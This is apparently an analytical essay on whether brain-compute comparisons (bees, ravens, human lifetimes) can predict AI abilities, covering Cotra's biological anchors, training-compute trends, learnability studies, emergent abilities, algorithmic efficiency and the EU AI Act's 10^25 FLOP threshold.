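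Shor's comparison of bees with an image network changes the first step of Cotra's calculation. Shor reasoned that if a bee uses a thousand times as much computation as a network for the same task, a transformative model might need a thousand times less than a human brain. Shor therefore replaced Cotra's central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with a range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴. With everything else unchanged, the median date for a transformative model moved from 2050 to 2035. Because the bee result was so uncertain, Shor advised readers to move only to about 2045. Shah's guess of a smaller correction led to about the same year.

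The middle of Shor's range is 10¹², four powers of ten below Cotra's figure, so each power of ten shifted the forecast by nearly four years. One of the four comes from dropping Cotra's assumption that a machine needs ten times as much computation as a brain, which is unrelated to the bee comparison. If a bee uses only four times as much computation as the network, as the fuller count of the network's operations suggested, the bee comparison accounts for only about two years of the shift. The calculation is so sensitive to its starting point that a forecast about the world economy depends on how many multiplications a small network does per photograph.

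### The missing algorithm

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. He argued that how much computation a mind needs depends on its algorithm, which nobody knew. The brain's operations show how much computation one design uses, but another could use far more or far less, and every discovery changes the amount. Cotra had in effect assumed the networks of 2020 with improvements arriving at a steady rate, whereas Yudkowsky expected progress to depend on discoveries as large as the transformer.

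Yudkowsky also noted that Moravec had used the same sort of reasoning in *Mind Children* (1988) to predict human-level AI for around 2010. Cannell says the same book gave a date of about 2028. Both readings have some basis, because Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010 and an ordinary computer to do so about twenty years later. The calculation doesn't determine which of these machines someone needs to find the right program.

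Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were better for estimating the latest date AI would arrive than for predicting the exact date. If known methods and enough computing power would produce it by a certain year, a better algorithm can only make it arrive sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect AI sooner than Cotra's median date, and Yudkowsky would have agreed.

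A reader of Shor's post had the opposite worry, that Cotra's method assumes somebody will know the right algorithm by the time the hardware is ready, when the core ideas might take decades to find. Karnofsky's reply doesn't address this, since a limit based on known methods holds only if those methods work. Cotra's spare 10 per cent covers some of the risk. The objection was serious in 2020 but is much weaker now, because developers have got much further with transformers than the reader feared. By August 2022 Cotra had moved her personal median to 2040.

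### Training runs since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of Cannell's human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.03 |
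| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | at most 10²⁶ | at most 10 |

Using the lower figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime makes all the multiples ten times larger. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. No run of that size has been disclosed, so either a developer has kept one secret or single runs have stopped growing so fast.

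The figure for Claude comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also led the 2020 study of scaling laws. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports the company's statement that most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less. This includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The claim covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more, and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for an early version of Fable.

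These figures show that raw training compute alone does not rank models by ability. Grok-3 had more than four times the training compute of most of the 2026 Claude models, yet it is much weaker. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, the factor Yudkowsky accused forecasters of fixing in advance. Cannell's rule is consistent with this result because it is conditional on efficient learning, but it can predict ability only if efficiency is measured separately.

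Many published estimates of training compute can't be used to test the rule. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using such a figure as evidence that compute predicts scores would be circular. However, on models whose true compute Epoch AI knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so compute and scores are correlated among language models of the same period. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because compute and scores may be related differently for them.

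### Equal pretraining, unequal ability

One way to fix the rule would be to measure how much a model learned from its compute. One such measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A better algorithm lowers the loss just as more compute does, so the measure accounts for efficiency. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

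Models with similar pretraining losses can differ substantially in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

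Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Over much of the same period, models' abilities improved faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

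In 2026 the pattern reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss in OpenAI's figures had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that measures of ability did not speed up to match. Some of the drop may be an artefact, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text from its own code. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The same is true of compute. Apart from the dates, Cannell's table contains no predictions of what a model will be able to do at a given amount of compute, such as 10²⁶.

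There is also no single rate for converting better algorithms into extra compute. Many improvements help small training runs little or not at all but help large ones a great deal. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which might save 10 per cent of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A bee's lifetime compute is smaller than either, at about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Developers chose their methods for runs a billion times larger than that, so the abilities of large models are poor evidence of what those methods could do with a bee's compute.

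A model's total also leaves out the compute used to search for its design. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development. In the third quarter alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at $140 million would be less than 2 per cent of that. Much of the rest of the research budget presumably goes on experiments and on models that nobody outside the company sees. Evolution was a similar search for animals' designs, and Cannell's rule leaves out both searches.

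### Proofs and dishes

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and a computer checked every step. That same month, leading language models controlling a simulated humanoid hardly ever managed to put a dish in a rack. Honeybees move reliably, yet a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has had about a billion times as much computation as Cannell's estimate for a honeybee.

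Cannell had expected robots to lag because they have little power to spare, the chips they can carry move data slowly, and good bodies are expensive. None of these reasons can explain the result with the dishes, because the robot was simulated and didn't have to carry its own computer. The training data is a likelier explanation. People have written down a great deal of mathematics, and a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and have each answer checked. There is no comparable record of what a hand feels and does as it handles a wet plate. If this explanation is correct, training with more compute on the same text would improve models' proofs much more than their handling of dishes.

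Cannell's rule still predicted better than its loose construction would suggest. The years it gave for human-level AI began in 2026, when a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Developers had passed Cannell's human figure of 10²⁵ FLOP with GPT-4 less than four years earlier, and by the time of the proof the largest known run was 50 times that figure. Cotra's main anchors required about 10³¹ FLOP or more, and six years of algorithmic progress at the assumed rate would have lowered that by less than a factor of ten. For mathematics, then, the lifetime anchor was the closest of the six. Cotra was forecasting a transformed economy rather than a proof, so it is too early to call the 2050 date wrong, but the 5 per cent weight on the lifetime anchor now looks too low.

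The rule fails where it treats ability as one quantity. Claude is better than nearly all mathematicians at some kinds of proof but worse than a six-week-old bee at steering a body, so whether it ranks above the bee depends on the task. Total compute is a fair guide to which models will do better overall when their data and training methods are similar. A bee and a language model share neither, so comparing their total compute doesn't show which tasks each can do.

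## What can a brain rule in or rule out at a given training scale?

A bee finds her way home with about a million neurons. To conclude from this that a model of the same size could do it too, we must assume that "size" is measured in the right unit, that the artificial parts are as capable as the bee's, and that training can find the right parameters from the data available. People who use this existence-proof argument rarely mention any of these assumptions.

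### What a bee proves about a model

A model needs between a hundred million and four billion parameters to match a bee's storage capacity. The claim that it could learn a bee's behaviour with the bee's lifetime compute of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP is much stronger, because that figure leaves out evolution, which supplied most of the bee's wiring.

Even a model with the right number of parameters may have parts that are less capable than a brain's. Beniaguev and colleagues used a network with 9.2 million parameters to imitate one simulated cortical neuron. If every bee neuron were as complicated and needed its own network, a bee's brain would be equivalent to about 9 × 10¹² parameters. There is little reason to think this is true of insects, but nobody has shown how few parameters would be enough.

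Training is the main difficulty in using animal brains to forecast what AI models will learn. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) separates expressivity, what a network could compute with the best possible parameters, from learnability, what standard training can get it to compute. A bee's abilities are evidence about expressivity rather than the learnability a forecaster needs to know about.

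### A network that can compute the Game of Life but rarely learns it

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) worked out by hand the 25 parameters of a small network that predicts the next step perfectly. They then trained 64 copies of this network from random starting values, on a million examples each, and only three learned the rule.

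More than half of the training runs succeeded once the network was three times the minimum width. Predicting two steps ahead took four times the minimum width, and for three or more steps even 24 times was not enough to make success likely. Because training makes small adjustments, a small network gets stuck from most starting points. When Springer and Kenyon took the starting values of a successful run and flipped the sign of one, training failed about a fifth of the time. A wide network contains many small ones, so it is more likely that at least one starts with values that let training succeed.

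Besides adding parameters, changing how each unit responds to its input can help a network learn. The output of the standard artificial unit stays flat or rises as its input grows, whereas the Game of Life rule needs an output that rises at two or three neighbours and then falls. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) replaced the standard function with a curve whose shape training could adjust. Their network had 34 parameters and learned the rule in all 128 runs. Squaring the input, which adds no parameters, worked in 15 of 16 runs, while the standard function failed in all 16. If a bee's neurons suit its tasks better than standard units do, a model with enough parameters for those tasks could still fail to learn them.

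Adding parameters doesn't always help either. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer and a 12-layer one to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Both got less than 1 per cent right. They got stuck on the middle digits of the answer, which depend on the most pairs of digits. The two-layer transformer reached 100 per cent when its training examples at first included the intermediate steps and the researchers then removed these a few at a time.

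In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) laid out the products of binary digits on a grid so that each step of the calculation involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the step from numbers of up to six binary digits and, by repeating it, could multiply 4,096-digit binary numbers. On the same grid, a transformer with 6,625 parameters learned the step but failed when it had to repeat it. In both studies the researchers supplied part of the method, much as evolution does for a bee.

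For some tasks the gap may be permanent. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers a proof that transformers cannot learn to tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one digit of the string changes the right answer, but a randomly initialised transformer almost always has many inputs for which no single-digit change affects its output.

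A bee shows at most that a network the size of its brain could do what the bee does. Training a network to do the same may require a larger one, a better-suited design or more helpful data, and we can't tell from the bee how much each is needed.

### Why small models can do things that small animals can't

If no small-brained animal does something, it doesn't follow that no small model can, because animals may lack an ability for reasons other than brain size. A wild emu may never solve a feeding puzzle because it has no need to. A bee isn't rewarded for learning grammar, never encounters a billion words of text, and lives for only about six weeks as an adult. Without language, animals can pass on little of what earlier generations learned, and a dolphin has no hands for making tools, however large its brain is.

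An animal's inability to do something doesn't rule it out for a smaller model, and writing is the clearest example. A mouse's cortex has about 14 million neurons and, at 7,000 synapses each, about 10¹¹ synapses. Mice can't write, but LLaMA-3 8B writes fluent text with a twelfth as many parameters. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models on simple stories made of words that a young child would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, which is less than the number of connected pairs of neurons in a fruit fly, wrote fluent stories of the same kind.

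One such case refutes the general claim, because that claim covers every ability. A particular skill might still need a large network, but anyone arguing this would have to show that small animals lack the skill because their brains have too little capacity, rather than because they were never taught it.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A statement such as "models below this size can't do it" makes most sense if abilities appear abruptly at a definite size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In an example from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent on a test, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per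 cent. According to *Emergence* (2025), several abilities in the 2022 data appeared at around 10²² FLOP of training.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates the illusion of such jumps. Suppose a model has to get five digits right to score a point. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent, its score leaps from 3 to 59 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that smoother measures, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token, improve gradually and predictably with scale.

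But scoring can't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some abilities suddenly began to improve at a certain pretraining loss even when the researchers used continuous measures. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation for both findings. They trained small transformers on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, and tested them on numbers slightly longer than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew, but anyone who trained only one network of each size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

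Networks with only one layer also never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were. But a few runs succeeded at sizes well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar luck in language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions that differed only in their random start. In one task, every model with at least 160 million parameters learned to continue a repeated list of numbers, but some smaller ones never did. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models.

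Baherwani and colleagues then took a copy of a model saved just before the jump and replaced its attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, with those from just after the jump. The copy immediately gained most of the ability. Before the swap, it could already do most of what the task required but had not yet learned which tokens to draw on.

The size at which an ability "appears" is therefore the size at which training usually succeeds with a given method. The smallest network that can learn the task may be much smaller, and a single failed run is weak evidence that the task is impossible at that scale.

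### How fast thresholds fall

Better methods and data also lower the size at which training usually succeeds. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a ratio that they call capability density:

capability density = parameters a reference model needs for the same score ÷ actual parameters

Sun Maosong's team at Tsinghua University trained a series of small reference models, estimated how scores rise with size, and then worked out how large a reference model would have to be to match each published model. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, for example, did about as well as Mistral-7B, which came out four months earlier and is nearly three times as large. The university's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes the version of this analysis the team published in 2025, which covers 51 open models.

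| What falls, for a fixed ability | Rate | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Halve every 3.5 months, or about 11-fold a year | February 2023 to April 2025 | Tsinghua University |
| Training compute | 16- to 60-fold a year | 2023 to 2025 | MIRI |
| Training compute | About 10-fold a year, probably between 2 and 50 | Recent years | Epoch AI |
| Cost of matching GPT-2 | 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year | 2019 to 2026 | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* |

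MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the model that reached each score with the least training compute, and tracks how that minimum fell. The method relies on very few models per score. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates the fall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates of the fall ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and gives tenfold as a best guess.

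Whether gains in training efficiency help small runs depends on what caused them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, and a better balance between parameters and training data. Both help large runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Its figures for the largest runs are extrapolated over several powers of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, puts all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 at less than tenfold, and credits much of the remaining progress to better data.

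Some of that data comes from larger models. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, just as a bee's lifetime compute leaves out evolution. Xiao and colleagues also found that distilled models usually had a lower capability density than the originals, so they lost more ability than their smaller size alone would explain.

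Models still need as many parameters to store facts as they used to. Li (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, 2026) tested models on facts of varying obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size predicted the score well. In a similar set of 100 models, newer ones knew no more than older ones of the same size. The need to store such facts sets a firm lower limit on the size of a knowledgeable model, a limit that comes from testing models rather than from studying animals.

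The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability is falling, which also undermines the claim that models will rank by compute because brains do. Raven brains have barely changed since 2023, but a language model from 2026 can match one from 2023 that took many times more compute to train.

### Can a model trained on 10²⁰ FLOP learn to plan?

Someone who claims that a model trained on 10²⁰ FLOP cannot learn goal-directed planning could cite the raven, which saves a tool for later use and has a lifetime compute of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the time it breeds. Apes have larger brains and take longer to mature, so their lifetime compute is higher. On this evidence, planning takes more than 10²⁰ FLOP.

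*Portia* seems to refute this claim. It chooses a detour before setting off, yet a year of its brain activity comes to only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, at 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron and using Watts's figure of 600,000 neurons, which is probably too high. But the skill is probably innate, so a supporter of the claim can reply that the computation behind it took place during evolution. A supporter can also say that a bumblebee with a ball is combining habits, though an opponent can explain the raven's behaviour in the same way. The evidence from brains doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because the answer depends on what counts as planning and whether evolution's computation is included along with the animal's.

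The Sokoban network settles at least the claim as stated. We can bound its training compute by assuming that all of its roughly one million parameters are used at each of the board's 64 squares, in each of the three rounds per move, at 6 FLOP per use. That gives 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP per move, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for 250 million moves, which is about 300 times less than 10²⁰. The network forms plans and acts on them, as Bush and colleagues showed by editing the plans.

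The claim is more plausible if it refers to planning in general, such as organising a journey or a research project, rather than solving one kind of box-pushing puzzle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 after three hours of training on eight H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, this takes at most 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-2, from 2019, writes fluent paragraphs but is very poor at problems with many steps.

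Training may also be part of the difficulty. *Mind The Gap* (2025) reports that networks learn shallow calculations, which they can do in parallel, more easily than long chains of steps, and most plans are chains of steps. Nanochat shows what one good recipe produces at this scale, but it does not rule out a better one. Only a trained model could prove the broad claim wrong. Until someone builds one, the claim reasonably describes current methods, though it could be out of date within a few years.

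### The EU's line at 10²⁵ FLOP

Lawmakers face the same problem when they use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and can change the threshold. The threshold happens to equal Cannell's figure for the compute a human uses while growing up and learning, but the match is no reason to trust the threshold.

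A better argument for the 10²⁵ FLOP line is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test its abilities until later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy because it correlates with test scores. The line also spares small developers. At the prices assumed for Cotra's anchors, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, far beyond the budget of a student or most small firms. In 2025 Epoch AI could identify only 33 models above the line and another 22 that might have been. Much of that uncertainty affects only outsiders, since developers know how much compute they used.

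Over time, however, a fixed compute threshold covers too many models. Epoch AI's median projection was that about 30 notable models would exceed even 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will be unremarkable by then, so the obvious response is to raise the threshold.

One reason to lower it is that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls over time. The table shows how far it would fall for an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, at Epoch AI's best guess and at both ends of its range.

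| Fall per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and three years later, training nanochat with 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP gave it the abilities of GPT-2. Gains that depend on scale are smaller in small runs, and a small model can't store as many facts as GPT-4. But even a twofold fall in the compute needed would bring the ability well under the line within a year. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small reasoning models from OpenAI, were probably already below it.

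*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if this continues, rules based on compute could become unworkable, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware to detect the same level of ability.

No single threshold can keep the list of regulated models short and also catch every dangerous one. The threshold is an easy and sensible way to choose which models to examine first, but it doesn't reliably show that models below it are harmless. The Commission will therefore need to test some of those too and use its power to designate them.
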